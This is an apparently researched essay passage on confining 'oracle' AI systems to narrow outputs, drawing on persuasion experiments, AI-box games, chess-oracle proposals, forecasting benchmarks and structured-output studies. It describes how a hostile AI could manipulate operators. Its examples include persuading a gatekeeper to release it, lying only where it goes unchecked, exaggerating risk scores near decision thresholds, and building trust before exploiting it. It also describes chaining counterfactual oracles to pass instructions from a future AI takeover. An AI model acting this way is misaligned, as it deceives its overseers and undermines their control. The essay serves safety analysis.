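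It doesn't apply to the bank. People ask whether a bank will fail because its failure would matter, so the disaster is already one of the possible outcomes. Even if the newspaper rounded the AI's forecast to "above 50%" or "below 50%", cutting it from about ten bits to one, the AI could still cause the panic. Showing the forecast only to a regulator would protect the bank better, even if the regulator received every decimal place, because the depositors wouldn't see it and react.

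## Experiments on influence with and without words

In theory, an AI that can output only a number can still steer a decision. How much more influence words would give it depends on how people behave, and experiments have tested parts of this question.

### The AI-box games

Yudkowsky started the AI-box experiment in 2002 to answer people who said that no AI could talk them into releasing it, because they could always say no. Two people chat privately by text for at least two hours. One plays the AI, and the other plays a gatekeeper with sole power to release it. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including by refusing to be convinced. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. The players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more.

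Yudkowsky played the AI in two games that year and won both. Other people then offered to play for thousands of dollars. *AI-box experiment*, an encyclopedia article, quotes Yudkowsky's account of playing three more games, winning the first and losing the next two before giving up. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a gatekeeper's defeat in a later game.

Yudkowsky's AI-box games are a good counterexample to the view that people can always refuse, but he calls them "strictly anecdotal evidence". Three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Because the transcripts are secret, outsiders can't tell what persuaded the gatekeepers or whether it would work on a trained operator.

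The games also provide little evidence about narrow output, because the AI player could always write freely. The rules excluded the main danger of a narrow channel, which is that people act on bad advice. The AI player didn't win even if the gatekeeper accepted a blueprint that would obviously let a real AI escape. A better test of an oracle would have been a variant Yudkowsky suggested, in which the AI player could also win by tricking the gatekeeper into accepting a harmful gift, with a third person as judge.

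### Conversation compared with a fixed message

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) later measured AI persuasion on a much larger scale in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, testing 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average.

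Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead. Conversation with GPT-4o shifted opinions by 2.94 percentage points more than its fixed message did, an increase of 41%. For GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.60 points, or 52%. The fixed messages must therefore have shifted opinions by about 7 points and the conversations by 10 or 11. On these figures, operators who banned conversation but still read 200-word answers would remove only about a third of the AI's persuasive effect. A seven-turn conversation contains more text than one short message, so part of the extra effect may come from the amount of text.

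The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or what looked like facts. A prompt to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. But with the facts-and-evidence prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the conditions that made models most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

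The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. One model made more false claims when instructed to make things up, but it was no more persuasive. An operator who checked every statement might therefore catch many errors and still be persuaded.

Giving a model personal information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average. Babcock and colleagues suggested that developers prevent an AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs. That may be worthwhile for other reasons, but it would probably do little against this kind of persuasion.

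### What happens when the AI writes less

A later series of experiments varied how much the AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours each and earned more money if they persuaded more people, but the AI was still more persuasive. Of the people who at first opposed the statement under discussion, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

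The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters using the AI that had beaten them. They also tested an AI that had to write messages as short as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The shifts below are in percentage points, relative to people who chatted about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 8.3 |
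| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | about 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 294 | about 13.9 |

The limits shortened the AI's messages by about 80%, from very roughly 1,800 bits to 330, and reduced its persuasive effect by about 30%. This is the best available evidence on how persuasion depends on the size of a channel, but it supports the case for throttling only weakly, because most of the effect remained. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it can't show which mattered.

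The number of checkable claims fits the results better. It fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the shift in opinion rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each halving of the number of claims reduced the shift by about the same number of points. Going from 37 claims to 12 is about 1.6 halvings, so the AI's effect fell by about 2.6 points per halving. The first few claims in a conversation therefore matter much more than the last few, and a limit has to be very tight to remove most of the effect. The pattern doesn't extend to an AI that outputs only a number, because a bare number contains no argument.

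Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The last experiment in the series used real money to test whether a conversation could change what people do, not only their opinions. Each of 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a conversation about something else, and a conversation with an AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

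*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no such effect. Participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity, and discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person didn't change what they gave. The study had about 150 people in each group, so it could have missed a small effect, but it would probably have detected one as large as in the fundraising experiment. The results may differ because the fundraising AI was instructed to get donations, while participants in this study talked to an adviser, in which case the AI's aim mattered more than its ability to talk.

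The effects also faded. The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on a new donation decision was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading matters less for an oracle, because operators may act on its answer the same day and be unable to undo what they did.

### One-word answers and explanations

Operators who ban explanations will still read the answers. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested how much a false answer can sway people without an explanation. Their 1,192 participants each rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half of the participants rated news headlines and the rest trivia. Some saw only "This is true" or "This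 is false", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. About half of the verdicts were deceptive, which the researchers revealed only at the end.

A deceptive verdict without an explanation raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. The verdict alone, which carries one bit, therefore accounted for about 70% of the total effect in both cases.

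This result is evidence against the idea that an AI needs words to mislead people. It also partly supports short lists, since removing the explanations removed about 30% of the effect. But the participants had no reason to suspect the AI. Those who trusted it more were more easily misled by bare verdicts, so operators who know that an oracle may be hostile should be harder to fool with a single word. Deceptive explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were also less effective at making people believe false headlines.

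An honest explanation can also lead people to trust an answer too much. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI disagreed with a participant's first choice. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who saw a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when it was right and 73.3% when it was wrong. The explanations made them more willing to switch but barely helped them decide when to switch.

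Explanations don't always make advice more influential. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice. Half also saw a short paragraph explaining the recommendation.

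The researchers placed each final portfolio on a scale where 0 was the conservative recommendation and 1 the aggressive one. On average, the portfolios of people who saw the aggressive recommendation were 0.37 higher on this scale than those of people who saw the conservative one. If one recommendation had put 60% of the money into risky products and the other 20%, the average share in risky products would have differed by about 15 percentage points. The explanation made no detectable difference.

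The two results may be compatible, because the explanations in Danry and colleagues' experiment offered new evidence, much of it misleading, while the pension explanations described the reasoning behind the portfolio in general terms. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that people respond to factual claims would then explain why only the first kind had an effect. Neither pension portfolio was meant to mislead, so the pension experiment doesn't show what a hostile adviser could have achieved with the same paragraph.

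The pension experiment also shows how much an AI can influence people who don't fully trust it. Of the participants, 81% changed their portfolio, and almost all of those moved towards the recommendation, but they went only about half of the way. For a pension, going half of the way has about half of the effect. Judges and doctors who receive a numerical risk score often have to make a yes/no decision instead. Suppose a doctor operates if the risk of a stroke is above 30%, and thinks that a patient's risk is 20%. An AI gives a score of 60%. If the doctor moves 37% of the way towards the score, the new estimate is

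20% + 0.37 × (60% − 20%) = 34.8%

and the doctor operates. A score that the doctor mostly discounts can therefore change the whole decision. A hostile AI could look for patients whose risk was close to the threshold, where a small exaggeration would be enough. Experienced doctors might give the score less weight than the savers gave their recommendations, but then the AI could exaggerate more.

### Steering people through rewards

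An adversary can also steer people without giving any advice. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained AIs to do this in three simple games. They first trained a neural network on data from people playing each game normally, to predict what a person would do next. They then trained an adversary against this simulated person and tested it on real people.

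In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen. A smiling face meant they had won a cent, and a sad face meant they hadn't. The adversary's task was to get them to choose one target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square. To steer the players, it placed the other square's rewards on turns when it predicted they wouldn't choose that square. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, although the equal numbers of rewards might suggest 50%.

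Each face carries one bit, so the adversary sent each player at most 100 bits over 100 turns, about as much information as 17 words of English. It also didn't lie, because players received every reward it had assigned to their choice. But the players had no other information and very little at stake. An operator with independent evidence about the two options should be much harder to steer.

The second game tested attention. Players had to press a key when they saw one shape and do nothing when they saw another, rarer shape. The adversary controlled only when the rare shape appeared and couldn't see how players responded. The 139 players made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The effect was smaller here, perhaps because the adversary had no feedback, but the games are too different to be sure. In any case, operators can easily withhold feedback from an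 oracle by not telling it which of its answers they acted on.

The third game most resembles a long relationship with an oracle. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest any of it with the AI. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the AI returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. An adversarial AI whose goal was to earn as much money as possible began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from its 209 partners than an AI that made random repayments.

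A choice among five repayments carries about 2.3 bits, so the adversary needed only about 23 bits over ten rounds to win people's trust and exploit it. This strategy worked because its reward was its total over all ten rounds. If it had maximized only its reward for the current round, as Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracles are supposed to, it would have kept everything from the start and people would soon have stopped investing. The result supports their view that an AI restricted to a short list of answers also needs an episodic reward. The same method could also help people. An adversary rewarded for equal earnings repaid more and reduced the gap between the two players.

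More recently, *Position* (2025) applies this approach to people who make decisions with an AI's help. It argues that security tests should account for human behaviour, and introduces an attack that depends on timing. An oracle that may answer only "yes" or "no" can still choose when to give a wrong answer, for example after a long run of correct ones.

### Advice from a chess oracle that may be hostile

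Chess offers a safe way to study advice from a system much more capable than the person it advises. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021) proposed training two kinds of chess oracle, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose. The player would get one at random, knowing the odds but not which kind it was. Hostile oracles would be common enough that always following the advice would be worse than always ignoring it.

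A hostile oracle can't just recommend terrible moves, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good to a person but turn out badly later. A friendly oracle also has trouble winning the player's trust, because the best move may look strange and a hostile oracle can say anything a friendly one can.

Miller and colleagues want to know how likely the oracle has to be friendly before its advice is worth using. Suppose that following a friendly oracle raises the player's chance of winning by a, and following a hostile one lowers it by b. If the oracle is friendly with probability p, following it helps when

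p × a > (1 − p) × b

which means that p has to be greater than b / (a + b). Take a player who would win half of their games without help. If a friendly oracle raises this to 90% and a hostile one cuts it to 10%, then a and b are both 40 points, and the oracle has to be friendly more than half of the time. If the player can spot the worst advice, so that a hostile oracle only cuts the chance to 40%, b is 10 points and the oracle is worth using even if it is friendly only a little over 20% of the time.

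The proposal allows different kinds of message, including a single move, several moves, and moves with reasons. In a position with 35 legal moves, naming one conveys about 5 bits. Reasons might lower b by helping the player see what is wrong with a bad move, or raise it by making the move sound convincing. Comparing the threshold for bare moves with the threshold for moves with reasons would show which effect is stronger.

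People have since played a few informal games of this kind, with human advisers instead of AIs. In the first game of *Deception Chess* (2023), a weak player called Alex took advice from three stronger players, two of whom were trying to make him lose to a computer. Alex won, but he thought it 70% likely that one of the deceivers was the honest adviser. It helped that he mostly judged the moves rather than the people. He was also lucky, because one deceiver invented a danger to steer him away from what looked like the best move, and the danger turned out to be real. The organiser arranged only one more game, which a beginner lost while short of time and confused by chess notation.

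In *AI debate*, a chess player wrote the lines for two imaginary AIs, at least one of them deceptive, and invited readers to question them about a position. One reader asked several careful questions, tried a bluff, and then chose the deceptive AI's move with 75% confidence. According to a chess program, the honest AI's move would have put the reader's side ahead by the equivalent of about two pawns, while the deceptive AI's move put it behind by the same amount. The reader had never asked the honest AI about the flaw in the other's argument.

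These games are too few to show how often people would be fooled. All of them also allowed free discussion, so they can't show whether the deceivers would have done better or worse if they could only name a move.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared the same capable, ill-intentioned adviser when it can send free text, a number or only one bit. Researchers have studied some parts of this comparison separately. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) has participants talk to an AI adviser that has a hidden incentive. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows participants forecasts that the experimenters have deliberately shifted. If the true answer is 100 and one AI forecasts 110, another forecasts 90, so that a person who averages them will be right. These false numbers are meant to help the participant, whereas a hostile oracle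 would choose false numbers that cause harm.

The closest experiment is by Danry and colleagues, who compared a deceptive one-bit verdict with the same verdict plus an explanation. But the researchers, rather than the AI, chose when it lied, and they made about half of its verdicts deceptive. A real oracle that lied that often would soon be caught if anybody checked. A capable one would lie only on questions where it mattered and nobody was likely to find out.

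A fair experiment would also have to train the adviser separately for each format. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested an adversary developed for human players on a simple learning program, it got the program to choose the target square only 55% of the time, while an adversary trained on that program managed 73%. An AI that had learned to mislead people in conversation might do just as badly if researchers limited it to one bit without retraining it, which would make narrow output look safer than it is.

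## What number-only output costs in usefulness

Even if number-only output prevented most manipulation, operators would have to weigh that against the work it rules out. Some valuable answers are very short. Suppose a laboratory has 1,024 candidate drugs and knows that exactly one works. Testing them in random order would take about 512 trials on average. An oracle could identify the right drug in 10 bits and save almost all of those trials. But if none of them works, the laboratory needs a new drug, which takes a much longer answer to describe. Specifying a new 200-amino-acid protein takes about 860 bits, because each position can hold any of 20 amino acids.

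| Task | What the AI has to supply | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best of 1,024 candidate drugs | One item from a list | 10 |
| Forecast an event | A probability to three figures | about 10 |
| Find the worst bug in a million lines of code | A line number and one of sixteen types of bug | about 24 |
| Design a protein of 200 amino acids | A sequence | about 860 |
| Write a program of 500 lines | Code | very roughly 15,000 |
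| Set out a new theory in 10,000 words | Prose and equations | very roughly 60,000 |

The last two figures assume about one bit per character, as in ordinary English.

People can list the possible answers to the first three tasks in advance, but the other tasks require the AI to produce something that doesn't exist yet. A new protein of 200 amino acids could in principle also be chosen from a list, but that list would have 20²⁰⁰ entries, too many for anyone to read.

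### When the right option isn't on the list

Operators can sometimes build a long answer out of short ones that they check one by one, as in the search for the leaking pipe. Suppose programmers have divided a program into 50 functions, written tests for each, and collected 16 versions of every function. An oracle can pick a version of each function with a 4-bit answer. This works because the programmers knew beforehand which functions the program needed. The method fails for the protein because the laboratory can't test the first amino acid until it has all 200.

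The method also fails when nobody has thought of the right answer. In 1900, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. They could have asked an oracle to choose between an undiscovered planet, a cloud of dust near the sun, and a slightly different exponent in Newton's inverse-square law. An honest oracle would have answered "none of these". That would have saved them some fruitless searching, but it wouldn't have told them that gravity curves space and time, which Einstein worked out in 1915.

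A weaker AI that the operators trust could write the options instead. If it drafts 1,024 designs and each has a probability q of solving the problem, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)¹⁰²⁴

If q is 1 in 200, this is over 99%, and the oracle only has to pick out a good draft. If q is one in a million, this falls to about 0.1%. So the oracle's judgement is very useful for problems the weaker AI can occasionally solve, but almost useless for problems far beyond it.

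### What people wanted to ask

Entries to Armstrong's 2019 competition, *Contest*, proposed uses for an AI under these limits. One entrant wanted a screenplay that would raise public support for research on extending human life. In the first version, a counterfactual oracle would predict the whole script. The entrant worried that the oracle might include subversive messages, so they entered a second version in which people commission several screenplays and a low-bandwidth oracle ranks them. The entrant accepted that the resulting film might have less impact.

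In another entry, the oracle would look for the most serious bug in a piece of software. It would name a place in the code and a type of bug, experts would search there, and its reward would depend on how serious the bug was. This is close to an ideal question, since people can check the answer quickly but wouldn't easily have found it themselves.

Some entries described as low-bandwidth would let the oracle send much more information than it seemed. In one, the oracle would name the neighbourhoods to evacuate before a natural disaster. Each neighbourhood is either in the evacuation zone or outside it, so an answer covering 1,000 neighbourhoods carries 1,000 bits, more than half as much as a 300-word essay.

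Armstrong turned down several questions, such as "Which direction to work on AI Safety is the best?", because they came without a list of answers. He said a counterfactual oracle might be able to answer them after some changes, but that this would be highly dangerous if its output were unrestricted. Another entrant asked for the most likely solution to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens. That question had a short list of answers, but nobody would know which was right by the end of the episode, so the operators couldn't score the oracle. Armstrong referred the entrant to a rule he had added after seeing some early entries, which required a fixed episode length and a way to calculate the result.

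The same problem affected an entry whose question needed only a one-bit answer, "Should we release AI x that we're convinced is aligned?" A commenter objected that there was no obvious way to reward a correct answer, and warned against letting the oracle "control you with a single bit". An entrant who wanted to ask "What is good?" learned that operators would need to define good before they could score the reply.

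Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020. Wei Dai won the prize for counterfactual oracles and shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S. Dai's low-bandwidth oracle would help prevent crime by naming a location and a place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. If investigators found enough evidence, they would search further and reward the oracle according to how serious the crime was. If the oracle can name any 10-by-10-metre square of land and one of eight places to look, its answer carries about 43 bits.

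In William_S's entry, people list possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI, and the oracle picks one. They then spend a fixed period thinking about that one and a random alternative. The alternative serves as the comparison, as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's research-funding example.

Both of these entries use the oracle to direct people's attention and leave people to find the crime or the flaw. The best counterfactual entries also rely on human work. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, they use the oracle to find out what people would have achieved by doing the work themselves. For example, Dai suggested predicting the best future posts on a forum for AI safety research. Readers would get years of human progress early, but only what people could eventually have written themselves.

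These questions are slow to score. If experts must work for months to determine each reward, an oracle that learns from its rewards will have very few to learn from. Developers would have to train it mainly on quicker questions and hope that its skill carried over to the slow ones.

After the contest closed, somebody suggested letting the oracle point people towards the worst flaw in a plan by highlighting up to three paragraphs in a large collection of existing papers. Choosing three paragraphs from a million conveys about 57 bits. Operators would get an explanation of sorts, written entirely by people. The idea assumes that new problems usually resemble old ones, and it would not have helped with Mercury.

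### How good the forecasts are

Forecasting is the best-tested use of numerical answers. In October 2025, language models were still worse at it than superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters. A Brier score is the average squared error of a set of probabilities, so lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's later update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, extrapolated the trend and estimated that models would catch up in November 2026.

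They seem to have caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. A system from Cassi AI became the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms, and many of those questions require judgement about one-off events.

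Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The human scores come from 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, but they normally work in teams and update often. The systems could also see the prediction markets' prices and may have copied them. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters on the benchmark had done worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it. An operator gains little from an oracle that repeats a public price. The oracle would be most useful on questions with no market, but this benchmark provides less evidence about those.

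Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments that avoid the problem of old human scores, because ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots. Metaculus compares the best bots, as a team, with the professionals. On a question that resolves "yes", for example, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of 0 means that the two did equally well.

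| Tournament | Bot team's average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave 80% to something that happened, the bots would score −20 by giving it 65.5% and −0.26 by giving it 79.8%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the summer difference was far from statistically significant, though the four best individual forecasters were all human. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten, so operators shouldn't expect a good forecast from averaging every model they can find.

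Robert de Neufville, an experienced forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) in August, when bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition.

These scores measure accuracy, which requires more than calibration. In the spring tournament, 33% of the yes/no questions resolved "yes". A forecaster who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, but would have scored a poor 0.22 on the Brier scale and given no indication of which events were more likely. Operators can often improve calibration afterwards by comparing past forecasts with results. Metaculus' *FutureEval* notes that most winning bot makers do this, and also cap their bots' highest and lowest probabilities.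 A cap protects a bot's score, but it would be bad for an oracle that warns of disasters. If the lowest permitted answer is 1%, operators can't tell a risk of one in 100 from one in a million.

Operators also have to ask about the right event. One entrant in *Contest* had taken part in a forecasting project that asked whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters doubted that peace would last and gave a low probability. The countries did sign a treaty, which collapsed two days later. A perfect forecast would have been close to 100% and would have misled anyone who wanted to know whether the fighting would stop.

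People making a decision usually want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI now matches or beats top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that models did significantly worse on conditional questions like these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts still thought AI was behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

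Causal questions are harder still. If a bad economy tends to bring a party to power, the economy may be bad after that party wins even though the party didn't cause it. Researchers are studying such forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, and it did. Operators of a powerful confined AI would have good reason to ask it about AI progress.

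### Short answers and long reasoning

An AI may need to reason at length to produce a ten-bit forecast, but operators could delete the reasoning and keep only the number. Metaculus prompts its own bots to describe the status quo, one scenario that leads to "no" and one that leads to "yes" before giving a probability. In the spring tournament, it tested eight models at both a standard setting and one that allowed more reasoning, and all eight scored better with more reasoning. GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at the higher setting and 4.6 at the standard one.

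*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show that fixed formats make models reason badly. The researchers gave models school mathematics problems and asked for the answers in ordinary text or in JSON, a format that puts each item in a labelled field. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of the problems in text, 75% in JSON when it could choose its own fields, and only 49% in JSON when the researchers prescribed the fields. Almost all of the model's JSON was valid, so badly formed output didn't cause the drop.

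The order of the fields can matter a great deal. In another test, the models had to join the last letters of several names. With the strictest JSON setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the answer before the reasons, so it answered without reasoning first. On tasks that only required choosing from a list, such as picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases, strict JSON did about as well as text and sometimes better. Tam and colleagues suggest that the restriction kept models from giving answers outside the list.

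Will Kurt, who works for a company that makes software for structured output, published a rebuttal, *Say What You Mean*. Kurt noted that one of the study's prompts told the model to use a "tool" without naming one or mentioning JSON. Kurt reran three tests on one of the study's models, Llama 3 8B, with better prompts. Accuracy was slightly higher with structured output in all three, rising from 77% to 78%, from 73% to 77% and from 41% to 44%. The second test had only 150 questions, so the difference came from about six answers and could be chance. The rebuttal is good evidence that a strict format needn't do any harm, but Kurt's format left space for reasoning before the answer, so the results don't show that models can do without that reasoning. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024) called the rebuttal compelling but still found that the formats could lower performance.

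Later research has found the problem mostly in weaker models and when models have to reason inside the format. *The Format Tax* (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and writing. Structured output usually made open-weight models, which anyone can download, less accurate, but recent closed models lost almost no accuracy. Letting a model reason freely before it filled in the format recovered most of the lost accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, and another study in which strict enforcement lowered performance by up to 8.7 percentage points. Very small models seem to be most at risk, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that they may give a wrong answer in a valid format.

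*Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that software that blocks invalid output consistently improved results when the prompt asked for the same format the software enforced. But reasoning inside JSON could still be worse than reasoning in free text. The paper also cites a 2025 proof that limiting a model to a finite set of outputs, with no room to reason, reduces the range of problems it can solve.

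Operators can therefore let an oracle reason in ordinary language and restrict only its final answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a method that does this. Its output was always in a valid format, and it added only 5 to 20 tokens to each response. A capable model's number-only answer should then be about as accurate as one that comes with a written explanation, and the main drawback is that people don't get the explanation.

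### When the law requires reasons

People sometimes have a legal right to more than a number. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system and the decision seriously affects someone, such as refusing them a loan. That person can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

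Neither article requires the AI to write the explanation itself. A bank could use a bare credit score if it knew how the system calculated it and could tell the applicant which facts mattered. It couldn't do this with a score from an oracle whose reasoning nobody had seen. Letting the oracle explain its score wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the stated reasons might not be the real ones. An oracle that nobody trusts is therefore a poor choice for decisions about individuals, whether it answers in numbers or in words. The Act exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research, so a laboratory could still ask such an oracle to choose among its 1,024 drugs.

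### Whether operators would keep to the limits

A company that gets only numbers from its best AI will see competitors get programs and designs from theirs. It may then allow one-sentence explanations, then short reports, and eventually conversation. Babcock and colleagues made a similar argument about confinement in general.

An entrant in *Contest*, cousin_it, expected people to bend even a rule that protected them from a hostile AI. Operators could ask a counterfactual oracle to predict the message they would write to their past selves a week later. If they can consult another oracle before writing that message, they can include a message from the week after, and so on. A hostile AI that took power ten years from now could use this chain to send instructions to the present. Operators could prevent this by never using one oracle during the period that another is predicting, but cousin_it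 thought they would be tempted to use longer or overlapping periods because these would give them more power.

Supporters of number-only output can reply that it only has to work for rare, high-stakes questions. A company could use a weaker, better-understood model for everyday writing and keep the restricted oracle for perhaps twenty questions a year. It would give up very little, and it could review each question carefully. There is also little pressure to relax the format when software reads the answers. *The Format Tax* describes structured output as the default way to connect language models to other programs, and companies already pay for models that only pick from preset options.

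This reply is strongest when the high-stakes question is a choice between known options, such as which of several vaccines to manufacture. It is weaker for AI safety research, where operators may most want help from a more capable mind and the answer may be a new theory. William_S's entry offers a partial solution. Even if the oracle can't write the theory, researchers can use its output to decide which of their doubts about a plan to spend the next three months on.
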